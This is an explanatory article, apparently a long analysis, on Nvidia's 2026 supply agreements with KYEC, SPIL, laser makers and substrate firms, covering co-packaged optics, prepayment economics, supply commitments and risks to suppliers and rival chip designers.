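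KYEC has to keep the new machines in use to cover these costs, and it increasingly depends on AI chips to do so. AI brought in less than 10% of its revenue in 2024, according to Taipei Times (2025), while 理財周刊 cites market estimates of about 70% for 2026. The two sources may define AI revenue differently, but the increase is clearly large.

Chang warns that shorter product cycles make expansion harder and that demand becomes distorted as it passes along the supply chain (Wang, 2026, *KYEC warns AI demand is amplifying semiconductor supply-chain risks*). For example, if a cloud company, a server maker and a chip designer each order 10% more than they need, the testing company's orders will be 33% too high. KYEC may be able to use the same testers for several generations of chips if they can supply enough power, but it needs new probe cards and sockets for each design.

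## Optical engines for data-centre networks: SPIL

An accelerator has to exchange data with thousands of others over a network of switches and glass fibre. SPIL is to make many more of the optical engines that go into those switches. It aims to reach 15 times its present capacity by mid-2027 and about 30 times by the end of 2028, the steepest increase in the October announcement.

### Why thousands of accelerators need optical links

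When thousands of accelerators train one model, each works on a share of the data and combines its results with the others' before the next step, so one slow link can delay them all. Gilad Shainer, Nvidia's senior vice president of networking, described the whole data centre as the computing unit in an interview with Chen (2026), *Nvidia exec on progress of CPO production and pluggable optics*.

Copper cables work well inside a rack, but at 200 gigabits (billion bits) a second they reach only a metre or two, compared with hundreds of metres for glass fibre.

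Lambda, an American company that rents out AI computing, has a cluster in Quebec that gives an idea of the numbers. It connects more than 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra accelerators through switches with 144 ports each, according to Rojas (2026), in *Lambda connects 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs with NVIDIA photonics switches*. In a standard two-layer network, each first-layer switch uses half its ports for accelerators and half for the second layer. With 144-port switches, the most that such a network can connect is:

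**144 × 72 = 10,368 accelerators**

That is exactly 144 racks of 72 accelerators, so it is probably Lambda's design. It would need 216 switches with a total of 31,104 ports, or three ports per accelerator.

### Plug-in modules and co-packaged optics

In most data centres, each of those ports holds a plug-in module, a metal case about the size of a finger containing lasers and electronics. The module sits at the front of the switch, 15 to 30 centimetres from the switch chip, according to SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm. The electrical signal weakens and distorts as it crosses that distance on a circuit board, so the switch chip needs powerful transmitters, and the module needs a signal processor to clean up the data before the module turns it into light.

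Co-packaged optics make the electrical path so short that the engine doesn't need the signal processor and the switch chip can use weaker transmitters.

A laser in a separate unit supplies steady light that carries no data. A fibre brings this light to the engine, where it enters a waveguide, a thin strip of silicon that guides light much as a fibre does.

The modulator, a silicon ring about a hundredth of a millimetre across, sits next to the waveguide. If the light's wavelength fits a whole number of times around the ring, light leaks into the ring and the waveguide goes dim. A small voltage changes the fit, so more light gets past. The electronics vary the voltage about 100 billion times a second to produce four levels of brightness. Each level represents two bits, which makes 200 gigabits a second.

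The light then travels through a fibre to another switch or to an accelerator's network card. There, a germanium detector turns it into a faint electric current. An amplifier strengthens the current, and further circuits detect which of the four levels each pulse had and pass on the bits.

### How much power the short path saves

Estimates of the energy saving differ. SemiAnalysis calculates that co-packaged optics can cut the energy used to send data by more than 50%, and reports that many developers are aiming for 80%. Broadcom, Nvidia's main rival in this technology, sells a switch that uses up to 70% less power than plug-in modules, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA and Broadcom Begin Volume Ramp of CPO Switches* (2026). 张 reports in *英伟达CPO交换机全面量产，AI数据中心迈入“硅光时代”！* that Nvidia claims five times the network power efficiency, which would be an 80% saving if the figures are comparable.

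Engineers compare such links by energy per bit:

**energy per bit = power ÷ bits per second**

A plug-in module that handles 800 gigabits a second typically draws about 15 watts, or 19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per bit. The estimates would bring it down to:

| Saving | Power per port | Energy per bit |
|---|---|---|
| None (plug-in module) | 15 W | 19 pJ |
| 50% | 7.5 W | 9.4 pJ |
| 70% | 4.5 W | 5.6 pJ |
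| 80% | 3 W | 3.8 pJ |

With three switch ports per accelerator, a saving of 70% comes to about 32 watts, or about 2% of the 1,400 watts a Blackwell Ultra accelerator can draw. A cluster of 10,368 accelerators would save roughly 330 kilowatts. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is worth about $230,000 a year, which is trivial compared with the price of the accelerators. The saving matters more at a site that has reached its power limit, because the operator can use the spare power for more accelerators. Larger networks with a third layer of switches also save more, since they need five switch ports per accelerator instead of three.

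### How manufacturers assemble an engine

An engine consists mainly of a photonic chip, which holds the waveguides, modulators and detectors, and an electronic chip that controls them. TSMC makes the photonic chip and stacks the two chips together using a method called COUPE (compact universal photonic engine). In a technical article, NVIDIA puts the distance between the two layers at a few thousandths of a millimetre, which keeps electrical losses low.

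Attaching the fibres is harder. The light in a fibre occupies a spot about nine thousandths of a millimetre (nine micrometres) wide, and the spot has to meet the matching spot on the chip. If the two are the same size, the share of light that gets across is:

**share of light = exp(−offset² ÷ spot radius²)**

With a spot radius of 4.6 micrometres, an offset of 3 micrometres loses 35% of the light. If a lens widens the spot to a radius of 15 micrometres, the same offset loses only 4%. Nvidia's engines have tiny lenses that the manufacturer adds while the chips are still on the wafer, which makes alignment faster and allows it to be less precise. However, a wider beam is more sensitive to tilt.

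Heat is a problem because the ring modulators work only at the right wavelength, and a temperature change of a few degrees is enough to shift them away from it. The engines sit beside a switch chip that gets very hot, and its temperature changes with traffic. Tiny heaters keep the rings at the right wavelength, and liquid cooling removes excess heat. NVIDIA lists temperature sensitivity among the long-standing problems that it and TSMC had to solve before volume production.

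Yield is critical because each package holds many engines. Nvidia's Spectrum-X package has 32 around one switch chip. If each engine had a 99% chance of working when mounted, all 32 would work in only 72.5% of packages. At 99.9%, the share would be 97%. The plant therefore has to test the engines before mounting them, and the tester has to line up optical fibres as well as probe needles.

Nvidia attaches the engines in two ways. In its Quantum-X switches, groups of three engines plug into sockets, so a technician can replace a faulty group. In the Spectrum-X package, the plant solders each engine directly to the substrate. This suits automated production and fits more engines into the space, but a faulty engine is much harder to remove, and the switch chip beside it is expensive. The fibres attach through a detachable connector, so a damaged fibre doesn't ruin the package.

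SPIL does the bumping, assembly and testing for the package that holds the switch chip and optical engines, according to NAND Research's *NVIDIA Optics Supply Chain*. Fabrinet, a contract manufacturer, also builds co-packaged assemblies, and Foxconn puts the finished packages into switches.

### Which switches use the engines now

Nvidia sells two families of switches with co-packaged optics. Quantum-X Photonics uses InfiniBand, a type of network common in supercomputers, and Spectrum-X Ethernet Photonics uses Ethernet, the standard in most data centres.

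| Switch | Ports at 800 gigabits a second | Engines | Lasers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum-X Q3450 | 144 | 72 | 144 |
| Spectrum-X SN6810 | 128 | 32 | 128 |
| Spectrum-X SN6800 | 512 | 128 | 512 |

Each Quantum-X engine handles 1.6 terabits (trillion bits) a second in each direction and each Spectrum-X engine handles 3.2, so the SN6810 needs fewer than half as many engines as the Q3450.

Nvidia announced in May that Spectrum-X Ethernet Photonics was "now in production", but TrendForce found in July that Nvidia was shipping it only to selected partners. Full production began in August, according to PIC Magazine's *Taiwan’s CPO supply chain expands*. On 16 November, Lambda and Nvidia announced the Quebec cluster, which they called the world's first large-scale use of co-packaged optics for real AI work. The port count matches that of the Q3450, so the cluster probably contains about 15,600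 engines.

Nvidia hasn't disclosed how many of these switches it has shipped. Wccftech repeats a rumour from Taiwan that Foxconn had planned to ship more than 10,000 units in 2026 and then raised its estimates for 2026 and 2027 fivefold. Even the original number is hard to reconcile with Lambda's announcement, because a cluster of about 216 switches would hardly be the first large one if Foxconn were shipping thousands a year. The 10,000 figure may refer to something smaller than a switch, or most of the units may have shipped late in the year.

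### Fifteen times, then thirty

杨 reports that Nvidia and SPIL plan to increase engine capacity in Taiwan 15-fold by mid-2027, then double it by the end of 2028. *英伟达与矽品扩大共同封装光学合作 光引擎产能目标提升15倍* (东方财富网, 2026) describes the first target as 15 times the current level. If Nvidia meant an increase of 15 times, the total would be 16 times the current level, and 32 times after the doubling, so the wording matters much less here than it did for substrates.

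A 15-fold increase in about eight months requires growth of 40% a month, while doubling over the next 18 months requires only about 4%. Nobody could build a factory from scratch and fill it with approved machines in eight months, so SPIL must already have had the space and ordered most of the equipment by October.

Neither company has published the starting capacity or any number of engines. In a two-layer network that gives each accelerator 800 gigabits a second, the switches need 0.75 Spectrum-X engines per accelerator. These two starting levels are invented:

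| Engines a month in October 2026 | By mid-2027 | By the end of 2028 | Accelerators a month that this could connect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 |
| 10,000 | 150,000 | 300,000 | 400,000 |

AWS alone is to install an average of about 95,000 Nvidia accelerators a month until mid-2028. A 30-fold increase from 1,000 engines a month would give 30,000, too few to cover that one customer, while the same increase from 10,000 would give 300,000, about three times the number of accelerators. Full production of the switches began only two months before the announcement, which suggests a low starting level.

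It's also unclear which production steps the target covers. If SPIL assembles and tests engines from stacked chips that TSMC supplies, TSMC has to increase its photonic production by about as much. The October agreements don't cover that increase. TrendForce warns that silicon photonics capacity takes a long time to build and that these switches compete with AI chips for the same advanced packaging. SPIL agreed in November to expand accelerator packaging for Nvidia, so it will need engineers for both jobs at once.

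### The case for plug-in modules

When a plug-in module fails, a technician can replace it within minutes while the other ports keep working. A failed engine in a Spectrum-X package disables four ports, and replacing it probably means replacing the whole package, which shuts down all 128 ports.

Plug-in modules also come from many competing makers. A data-centre operator can buy them as needed, choose a cheap type for short links and a stronger one for long links, and change supplier if prices rise. With co-packaged optics, the operator buys the optics from the switch maker. Some plug-in modules now leave out the signal processor, which gets part of the power saving while keeping these advantages. The electricity saved by co-packaged optics is too small to outweigh them on its own.

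The better argument for co-packaged optics is reliability. Nvidia claims ten times as long between failures as with plug-in modules, and five times as long for AI applications to run without interruption. Suppose each plug-in module fails once in a million hours on average (an invented figure). A cluster like Lambda's, with modules at both ends of every link, would contain 41,472 of them, so one would fail about every 24 hours:

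**1,000,000 ÷ 41,472 ≈ 24 hours**

If the switch end of each link became ten times as reliable and the accelerator end kept its plug-in modules, the average time between failures would rise to about 74 hours. Most of the remaining failures would be at the accelerator end.

If each accelerator rents for $3 an hour, an idle hour in this cluster costs about $31,000. Avoiding eight idle hours a year is therefore worth more than the electricity saving. But well-designed software can route data around a broken link, so not every failure stops the work.

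Customers have yet to confirm Nvidia's tenfold claim. The first large cluster had only just been announced in November, and faults in parts that age slowly can take years to appear. Lasers fail more often than most other parts, so Nvidia has sensibly put them in separate units that a technician can replace without touching the switch, but operators have to trust that the engines themselves rarely fail.

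Nvidia isn't yet forcing operators to switch to co-packaged optics. When it introduced its first co-packaged switches, it said they would drive growth alongside plug-in modules, according to PIC Magazine's *NVIDIA launches its first co packaged optics products*. Operators who distrust the new technology can wait, so SPIL isn't guaranteed a buyer for every engine it will be able to make.

### Optical links between accelerators

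The engines described so far connect racks to one another. The much faster links between accelerators inside a rack still use copper, which is cheap and reliable over a metre. Nvidia plans to use optics in these links too. *Nvidia CPO roadmap positions TSMC COUPE for next AI infrastructure wave* (Chen, 2026) reports that Nvidia's roadmap raises rack bandwidth from about 130 terabytes a second in the Blackwell generation to more than 1,000 in Feynman. Wccftech dates Feynman's launch to 2028.

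This could become a far larger market for engines than the switches between racks. Nvidia normally counts both directions in such figures, so 1,000 terabytes a second means 500 each way, or 4,000 terabits. If all of it went through engines of 3.2 terabits, a rack would need:

**4,000 ÷ 3.2 = 1,250 engines**

That covers only the accelerators' end of the links. The network between racks needs about 54 such engines for 72 accelerators. Nvidia will surely keep copper for some of the shortest links, but even a partial switch from copper would help explain why it wants SPIL's capacity to double again in 2028.

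In October, Nvidia showed a prototype that places the optical engine on the silicon interposer beside the computing chips, instead of on the package substrate (Liang, 2026, *Nvidia unveils OOI CPO prototype for post-2028 AI needs*). The shorter path saves more power and fits more bandwidth into the same space. It also makes defects more expensive, because a bad engine could ruin a package full of processors and memory. Nvidia intends the new design for systems after 2028, so SPIL's present expansion mostly has to serve the current one.

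### The supply of lasers

Silicon guides light well but produces it very poorly, so the lasers are made of indium phosphide, a brittle crystal that few companies can grow and process well.

Nvidia says its design needs a quarter as many lasers as plug-in modules do. A Q3450 switch sends data on 576 lanes and has 144 lasers, so each laser supplies four lanes. But each has to be much more powerful than an ordinary laser, and these high-power lasers are in short supply. DIGITIMES reports that Lumentum, an American laser maker, had sold all its capacity to make them and expected to deliver several hundred million dollars' worth of its most powerful type in the first half of 2027. On 9 October, 张 reported that Lumentum's chief executive said the company's optical components were sold out until 2029 and that supply of some products fell as much as 70% short of demand.

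On 2 March 2026, Nvidia agreed to invest $2 billion each in Lumentum and Coherent, another American maker of lasers and optical components. NAND Research describes both deals as multiyear and non-exclusive. In each, Nvidia also promises to buy billions of dollars' worth of products and receives rights to future capacity. These are the optical suppliers whose lack of capital Shoquist mentioned. TechInsights' *NVIDIA Bets Big on Photonics and CPO* (2026) puts Nvidia's total photonics investments for the year at more than $6.5 billion.

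Lumentum plans to spend Nvidia's $2 billion on new laser factories in the United States. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Nvidia highlights role of optical networking as Coherent breaks ground* that Coherent started construction in June on an expansion of its plant in Sherman, Texas, with public and private funding. Coherent needs the space because its new data-centre orders were more than four times its shipments.

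New laser factories don't solve the shortage of indium phosphide, the crystal the lasers are made from. Most indium phosphide wafers come from Sumitomo Electric in Japan, Freiberger in Germany and AXT, an American company that produces in China. DIGITIMES reports that new producers need special high-pressure equipment, that certification in Japan can take up to 18 months, and that Chinese export controls have made the shortage worse.

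Each Spectrum-X engine needs light from four lasers, so making 30 times as many engines requires 30 times as many lasers. Lumentum and Coherent can shift some production from other products, and the starting number of lasers is probably small. But SPIL is due to reach 15 times its capacity in mid-2027, when Lumentum's existing factories will still be full. For a while after that, the number of new switches may depend more on the supply of lasers than on SPIL's capacity.

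## How prepayments and capacity reservations work, and who bears the risk

Laser makers, SPIL and Nvidia's other suppliers have to pay for new factories long before they know how much Nvidia will buy. To persuade them to build, Nvidia makes promises and sometimes pays in advance. Its supply commitments, which cover inventory, capacity and related purchases, reached $390 billion in November 2026, up from $279 billion a quarter earlier, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

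### Why a supplier hesitates to build for one customer

A factory building can stand for decades and many of its machines run for five to ten years, but Nvidia releases a new generation of accelerators roughly every year. A supplier that builds a factory for Nvidia is therefore betting that Nvidia will still want its output several generations later.

The supplier's bargaining position also weakens once the factory is finished. Suppose a substrate costs $60 in materials, labour and power, and the supplier needs another $40 to recover the cost of the factory. Before building, it can refuse any price below $100. Afterwards it has already spent the money on the factory, so even a price of $65 is better than leaving the machines idle. A large customer can wait until then and push for a lower price.

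Economists call this the hold-up problem. It is worse for a production line that only one customer can use, because any other buyer has to spend months approving the line before ordering. A supplier that expects this problem will build less capacity than its customer wants or none at all.

### Three ways to share the risk

With a prepayment, the supplier has the customer's money before it orders the machines. A reservation fee pays for holding capacity open, and the customer usually loses it if it doesn't use the capacity. With a minimum-purchase clause, the customer agrees to buy a certain quantity each year and pays for some or all of what it fails to take:

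**shortfall payment = (minimum quantity − quantity taken) × price × agreed share**

Here is an example with invented numbers. A supplier spends $1 billion on a production line and expects to earn it back over four years, at $250 million a year. After one year the customer stops ordering, and nobody else wants the line.

| Contract | Supplier has recovered | Supplier's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary orders only | $250 million | $750 million |
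| Reservation fee of $200 million | $450 million | $550 million |
| Prepayment of $600 million, non-refundable | $700 million | $300 million |
| Prepayment of $600 million, refundable | $250 million | $750 million |
| Minimum purchases worth 80% of the expected earnings | $850 million | $150 million |

In the prepayment rows, the customer uses $150 million of its credit in the first year and pays the other $100 million in cash. If the supplier can keep the remaining $450 million, it loses much less. If it has to return the money, the prepayment helped finance the line but didn't protect the supplier from a fall in demand.

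The minimum-purchase clause protects the supplier best in this example, but the supplier has to trust that the customer will be able to pay in a bad year. Nvidia's promise is worth a lot because its credit is strong. It sold $25 billion of bonds in June 2026 and paid only 4.6% a year on the five-year ones, according to its quarterly filing for the period to 26 July (Nvidia (2026)). A supplier can borrow from a bank against a promise from such a customer.

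Nvidia also takes on risk when it prepays. Its money is tied up if the factory opens late or produces poor yields, and if the supplier goes bankrupt, Nvidia may have to seek repayment alongside the other creditors.

### From payment to delivery

Suppose Nvidia prepays $1 billion and the supplier spends $1.25 billion on a new production line. The supplier delivers $500 million of goods each quarter, and the contract lets Nvidia pay half of each bill from the prepayment.

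| Stage | Nvidia's accounts | Supplier's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Prepayment | Cash falls by $1 billion; prepaid assets rise by $1 billion | Cash rises by $1 billion; money owed in goods rises by $1 billion |
| Construction | No change | Cash falls by $1.25 billion; factory assets rise by $1.25 billion |
| Each quarter's deliveries | Inventory rises by $500 million; prepaid assets and cash each fall by $250 million | Sales of $500 million; money owed in goods falls by $250 million; cash rises by $250 million |
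| After four quarters | No credit left | Nothing owed |

The supplier can't record the prepayment as revenue when the money arrives, because it hasn't delivered anything yet. It records a liability, usually called a contract liability or deferred revenue, and converts it to revenue as it delivers the goods. Nvidia records the payment as an asset and recognizes a cost only when it sells the accelerators that contain the parts.

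The prepayment therefore works much like an interest-free loan that the supplier repays in goods. At 4.6% a year, lending $1 billion for three years would cost Nvidia about $144 million in interest. Nvidia may recover some of that through lower prices. If the loan is large and long-term, accounting rules can require the supplier to record interest on it, even though the supplier pays no interest in cash.

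Nvidia also receives prepayments from its own customers. It reports that they paid $15.6 billion in advance in the six months to July, and that it recognised $13 billion of customer advances as revenue in the same period. It still held $2.8 billion in advances at the end of the period.

Nvidia's balance sheet has no separate line for money prepaid to suppliers. In July, before the October agreements, it had $3.4 billion of "prepaid expenses and other current assets" and $15.7 billion of "other assets". At least $5 billion of the "other assets" was shares in other companies, and another $0.8 billion or so was warrants, which are rights to buy shares. That leaves at most $13.4 billion across the two lines for prepayments to suppliers, and some of it must be for other things.

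### Public terms and private ones

KYEC has revealed the most about how its agreement works, including that it will deduct the prepayment from Nvidia's testing bills. Amkor's agreements have a published total value but no published prepayment figure. Nvidia has published a capacity target and dates for Kinsus.

Ibiden's prepayment is in the billions of dollars. In June, *輝達預付款力挺 IBIDEN砸5000億日圓搶攻AI載板商機* (吳, 2026) reported that Nvidia was already using prepayments to back a ¥500 billion expansion by the company (a little over $3 billion). A prepayment of even $2 billion would cover more than half of the plan as it stood then.

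The companies haven't published the prices, the minimum quantities or the penalties for late delivery. It's also unknown whether Nvidia can get any of its money back if it stops ordering, or whether it can claim the machines if a supplier fails. These terms determine who would lose most in a slump, so the size of a payment, such as KYEC's $1.1 billion, gives very little idea of how Nvidia and the supplier have divided the risk.

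### What the $390 billion contains

The quarterly filing for July is the best guide to the commitments. They were for data-centre systems, "primarily memory and manufacturing facilities", and covered both current and future products. They had grown from $119 billion to $279 billion in three months, and Nvidia gives the years in which they fall due:

| Fiscal year | Supply commitments due |
|---|---|
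| Rest of 2027 (to January 2027) | $92 billion |
| 2028 | $87 billion |
| 2029 | $88 billion |
| 2030 | $6 billion |
| 2031 | $5 billion |
| 2032 and later | $1 billion |

Nearly all of the money was due by January 2029. Nvidia had $92 billion due in the second half of fiscal 2027, but the products it expects to sell in those six months should cost roughly $66 billion to make. It was evidently buying parts ahead of its sales, or paying for some of them early.

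Nvidia lets suppliers buy parts in advance according to criteria it sets. It says in the filing that some of these agreements "may be cancelable, rescheduled, or adjustable" until it places firm orders, though changing them may cost extra. Nvidia doesn't say how much it could cancel.

The November total probably applies to 25 October, when the quarter ended. If so, it could include the agreements Nvidia announced on 21 October, but not those of 17 November. Suppliers delivered some of what Nvidia had ordered by July, which reduced its earlier commitments. Its new commitments must therefore have exceeded the $111 billion difference between the two totals.

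A year earlier, supply commitments were $50.3 billion, according to Boardroom Alpha. Nvidia's revenue roughly doubled over the following year, while its commitments grew almost eightfold. In October 2025 the commitments equalled about ten months of production costs at that quarter's rate, and in October 2026 they equalled more than three years.

That comparison overstates Nvidia's exposure if sales keep growing. Nvidia's forecast implies revenue of $742 billion in fiscal 2028, which would mean production costs of about $211 billion at the gross margin it expects for the January quarter. The $390 billion in commitments equals about 22 months of those costs. This is reasonable if the forecast is right, though the commitments would be very large if sales stopped growing.

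The disclosed prepayments are small compared with Nvidia's $390 billion in future commitments. KYEC's $1.1 billion is about 0.3% of that amount, and adding the full $2.8 billion value of both Amkor agreements brings the total to 1%. Even if Ibiden and SPIL each received $5 billion, which is only a guess, the total would be less than 4%. Money that Nvidia has already paid is no longer a future commitment, so the prepayments are mostly separate from the $390 billion. Nvidia's main financial risk comes from what it has promised to buy, especially memory.

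### The $530 billion and $540 billion totals

Larger figures have also appeared in the press. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* gives a total that matches the July filing, but most of it isn't guarantees:

| Commitment or guarantee | Amount |
|---|---|
| Supply and capacity | $279 billion |
| Cloud computing for Nvidia's own research | $29 billion |
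| Data-centre leases for Nvidia's own use | $25 billion |
| Investments in other companies | $25 billion |
| Capital spending | $8 billion |
| Promises to rent capacity from AI cloud companies | $36 billion |
| Data-centre leases Nvidia expects to pass on to others | $20 billion |
| Guarantees for customers | $108.5 billion |
| Total | $530.5 billion |

The same article says supply commitments rose by nearly $250 billion in one quarter, but the filing puts the increase at $160 billion.

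In November, Shilov reported that Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers had climbed to $540 billion. That figure probably leaves out the guarantees, which were part of July's $530 billion total. Supply commitments alone had risen by $111 billion since July, so the two totals can't cover the same things. Without the guarantees, the July total was $422 billion, and adding $111 billion gives $533 billion, which is close to Shilov's figure. Including the guarantees would bring the total to nearly $650 billion.

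Nvidia won't necessarily have to pay all of that. The largest guarantees, up to $105 billion for the OpenAI site in Ohio, start in stages as the data centres open, and Nvidia doesn't expect the first stage until fiscal 2029. Nvidia pays only if the tenant defaults in certain ways, and the guaranteed amount should shrink over each 20-year lease. Nvidia's promises to rent capacity also shrink as other customers use it.

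### How much to order when demand is uncertain

Whether Nvidia has ordered too much depends on how the cost of having too few parts compares with the cost of having too many. The newsvendor model is a standard way to work this out. It is named after a newspaper seller who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one.

Suppose demand for a product follows a bell curve with an average of 100 units and a standard deviation of 20. Each sale lost for lack of stock costs the seller 75, and each unsold unit costs 25. These figures are illustrative, though the split between 75 and 25 resembles Nvidia's gross margin of about 75%.

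One more unit is worth ordering as long as the chance of selling it, times 75, is greater than the chance of being stuck with it, times 25. The two sides balance when the order is large enough to meet demand 75% of the time:

**75 ÷ (75 + 25) = 0.75**

On a bell curve, that point is 0.674 standard deviations above the average:

**100 + 0.674 × 20 ≈ 113**

So the best order is about 113, even though the seller expects to sell at most 100 on average. High margins make it sensible to order more than it expects to sell.

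Now suppose the seller is ordering a single part that costs 2, such as a small component, and that running out still loses a sale worth 75. The order should then cover demand 97.4% of the time:

**75 ÷ (75 + 2) ≈ 0.974**

This gives an order of about 139. The average loss from shortages and leftovers changes like this:

| Order | Average loss with 25 at risk | Average loss with 2 at risk |
|---|---|---|
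| 100 | 798 | 614 |
| 113 | 636 | 265 |
| 139 | 994 | 93 |

The best argument for Nvidia's October agreements is that a test slot or a substrate costs far less than the accelerator that would be delayed without it, so it makes sense to have plenty of both. Supermicro made a similar choice when it built up stock of whole systems at its own risk.

But buying extra parts doesn't help if something else is scarcer. If there is only enough memory for 100 systems, the other 39 parts cost 78 and add no sales. The argument for buying extra is also weaker for memory itself, because memory is expensive and makes up much of Nvidia's commitments.

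Suppliers face the same uncertain demand as Nvidia but have different costs. Suppose a supplier earns 25 on each unit it sells and loses 75 on each unit of capacity that stands idle. It should build enough to meet demand only 25% of the time, which is about 87 units. Nvidia wants 113 or more, so the two companies disagree about how much to build even if they have the same forecast.

A non-refundable prepayment can close this gap:

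| Nvidia's share of the loss on idle capacity | Supplier's remaining loss per idle unit | Capacity the supplier builds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 87 |
| 50 | 25 | 100 |
| 67 | 8 | 114 |

Nvidia has to take on most of the risk to get the capacity it wants, which helps explain why it would pay a substrate maker in advance instead of just sending an optimistic forecast.

The bell curve leaves out the possibility of a crash. If there were also a 10% chance that AI spending collapsed and demand was only 50, the best order would fall only from 113 to 112. In a collapse, the buyer would have 62 units left over and make a profit of about 2,200 instead of the usual 6,900. Nvidia's margins would let it absorb the drop, but a supplier that earned 25 on each unit would lose money.

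### Past gluts and write-downs

The newsvendor model assumes that the buyer knows roughly how much demand to expect. Buyers in the chip industry have often misjudged it, especially after shortages.

During the pandemic, people bought large numbers of computers to work and study at home, and ABF substrates ran short. Chip companies ordered early and substrate makers started new factories. Some customers, including AMD, helped pay for capacity. But PC shipments fell by about 16% in 2022 and another 14% in 2023, just as new lines were opening. Unimicron's revenue dropped by about a quarter in 2023. 吳 warns that companies could again expand too much, driving down prices and profits.

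Each buyer may have been sensible to order extra if running out of parts costs three times as much as having some left over. But if every company along the supply chain does so, the substrate makers receive orders for more than is needed. The newsvendor model can't correct for this because it takes the demand forecast as given.

The glut ended, and by August 2026 Wang was reporting that AI had revived co-investment deals between chip companies and substrate makers. Some of the factories that looked unnecessary in 2023 have presumably been useful since, but a supplier with a large loan may not be able to wait three years for customers to return.

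Nvidia has misjudged demand several times as well. Cryptocurrency miners bought many of its graphics cards in 2017 and 2018, and then stopped. Investors are still suing Nvidia over what it told them about the miners' demand and its distributors' inventory. Nvidia reports that in March 2026 a court allowed them to sue as a group.

Nvidia ordered heavily during the shortage, and then demand for graphics cards fell again in 2022. In fiscal 2023 the company recorded charges of about $2.2 billion, or about 8% of its revenue, for unneeded stock and purchase obligations. The next year its revenue more than doubled because of AI. The graphics cards had lost value, but Nvidia could use its manufacturing capacity at suppliers for other chips.

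The largest charge, $4.5 billion, came after the US government required a licence in April 2025 to export the H20, an accelerator that Nvidia had designed for China. The charge was about 10% of that quarter's revenue. The chips and parts for the H20 were hard to use elsewhere, so Nvidia lost money on them even though demand for its other accelerators was growing quickly.

Nvidia doesn't normally record a purchase commitment as a liability, because it will get something useful in return. When it decides that it has promised to buy more than it will need, it records the excess as a liability and takes the loss immediately. In July 2026 this liability was $2.1 billion, less than 1% of the $279 billion it had committed. Nvidia therefore assumed in its accounts that it would need nearly everything it had promised to buy.

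### If AI spending falls

For fiscal 2028, Nvidia had a large safety margin in July. If production costs were 28.5% of revenue, it could use the $87 billion of supplies due that year with revenue of only about $305 billion. That is much less than the $424 billion it expects in fiscal 2027. The commitments it has added since then reduce the margin, but their due dates aren't public. Here is how the revenue it needs would rise if part of them fell due in fiscal 2028:

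| Commitments added since July that are due in fiscal 2028 | Total due | Revenue needed to use the supplies |
|---|---|---|
| None | $87 billion | $305 billion |
| $50 billion | $137 billion | $481 billion |
| $100 billion | $187 billion | $656 billion |

In the last case, revenue 12% below forecast would be enough to leave Nvidia with unwanted parts. The estimate is rough, because production costs include more than these supplies and Nvidia could run out of one part while having too much of another. But it's a reason to worry more about the November figure than the July one.

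Nvidia could afford a fairly large mistake. If 10% of the $390 billion turned out to be useless, the charge would be $39 billion, about half of the $77.5 billion operating income Nvidia reported for the October quarter. Nvidia could also stop buying back its shares, on which it spent about $39 billion in the first half of the fiscal year.

The main danger for Nvidia is that its other risks would get worse at the same time. Customers who couldn't raise money would order fewer accelerators, and some might also default on leases that Nvidia has guaranteed. Nvidia's shares in AI companies would lose value too. In July it had about $99 billion invested in other companies, and customers owed it $63 billion. GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2'26–FY'27 earnings* similarly says that the commitments secure supply and customers but leave Nvidia more exposed to financing problems and to partners that can't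 pay.

Doubts about AI spending date back to at least November 2025, when the analyst Daniel Newman asked, "Is this demand real?" (Fortune, 2025). In September 2026 several AI leaders called for slower development on safety grounds, although the analyst Brad Gastwirth told clients this wouldn't change the short-term outlook for data centres, Martin reports. Tom's Hardware reported that even Huang had apparently begun to question whether the buying strategy was sustainable before he resigned in November.

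The main reply to these worries is that Nvidia has reserved factory capacity as well as particular products. A laser drill or a tester can work on several generations of accelerators, so if Vera Rubin sold badly, Nvidia could use the same lines for its successor. It may also be able to delay some purchases until the successor is ready. Prepaid credit can keep its value if the contract lets Nvidia spend it later.

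This is a good argument when the problem is one disappointing product or a slump of a few quarters. It works better for memory factories than for finished memory stacks, which suit particular accelerators. It fails if AI spending stays low for years, because the next generation would need less capacity too. Nvidia might try to sell its reserved capacity to other chip designers, but they would probably be cutting their own orders.

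Suppliers would be in a worse position than Nvidia if demand fell, because a prepayment covers only the first part of a factory's life. KYEC's agreement, for example, ends when Nvidia has used up its $1.1 billion of credit, but the building and many of the testers should last longer. If demand has fallen by then, KYEC will have to find other work for them or accept whatever price Nvidia offers.

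## Effects on rival chip designers and on where chips are made

If demand for AI stays high, the new factories will be full, and chip designers that reserved less capacity than Nvidia may not get enough. AMD sells accelerators that compete with Nvidia's. Google and Amazon design accelerators for their own data centres, and Broadcom helps other companies design theirs. They all need substrates, advanced packaging, testing and memory, often from Nvidia's suppliers.

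At Morgan Stanley's technology conference in early March 2026, Huang said, "I think the fact that everything is scarce is fantastic for us," a remark PC Gamer used as a headline. He argued that customers with limited space and power will not waste them on equipment they are unsure about. He added that Nvidia had used its capital to secure everything it needed, from memory and wafers to cables.

### Signs that rivals are going short

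The most specific report is about Google. In January 2026, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Here’s Why Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Holds the Keys to AI’s Explosive Growth* relayed a Korean newspaper's claim that Google had cut its production target because it couldn't get enough CoWoS packaging from TSMC. Nvidia had secured more than half of TSMC's CoWoS capacity for 2026 and 2027. Liu and Chen, in *Google TPU demand remains strong, but CoWoS and memory cap 2026 production*, also expected shortages of packaging and memory to limit production of Google's accelerators (TPUs).

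AMD seems to have had similar trouble. Supply-chain sources quoted in DIGITIMES's *AMD deepens Taiwan supply chain ties with US$10B-plus push* said in May that AMD had limited access to CoWoS and was looking for packaging elsewhere.

Smaller designers are probably hurt most. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply in 2025, measured by value. A start-up can't prepay billions of dollars, and a supplier with full order books has little reason to approve its design.

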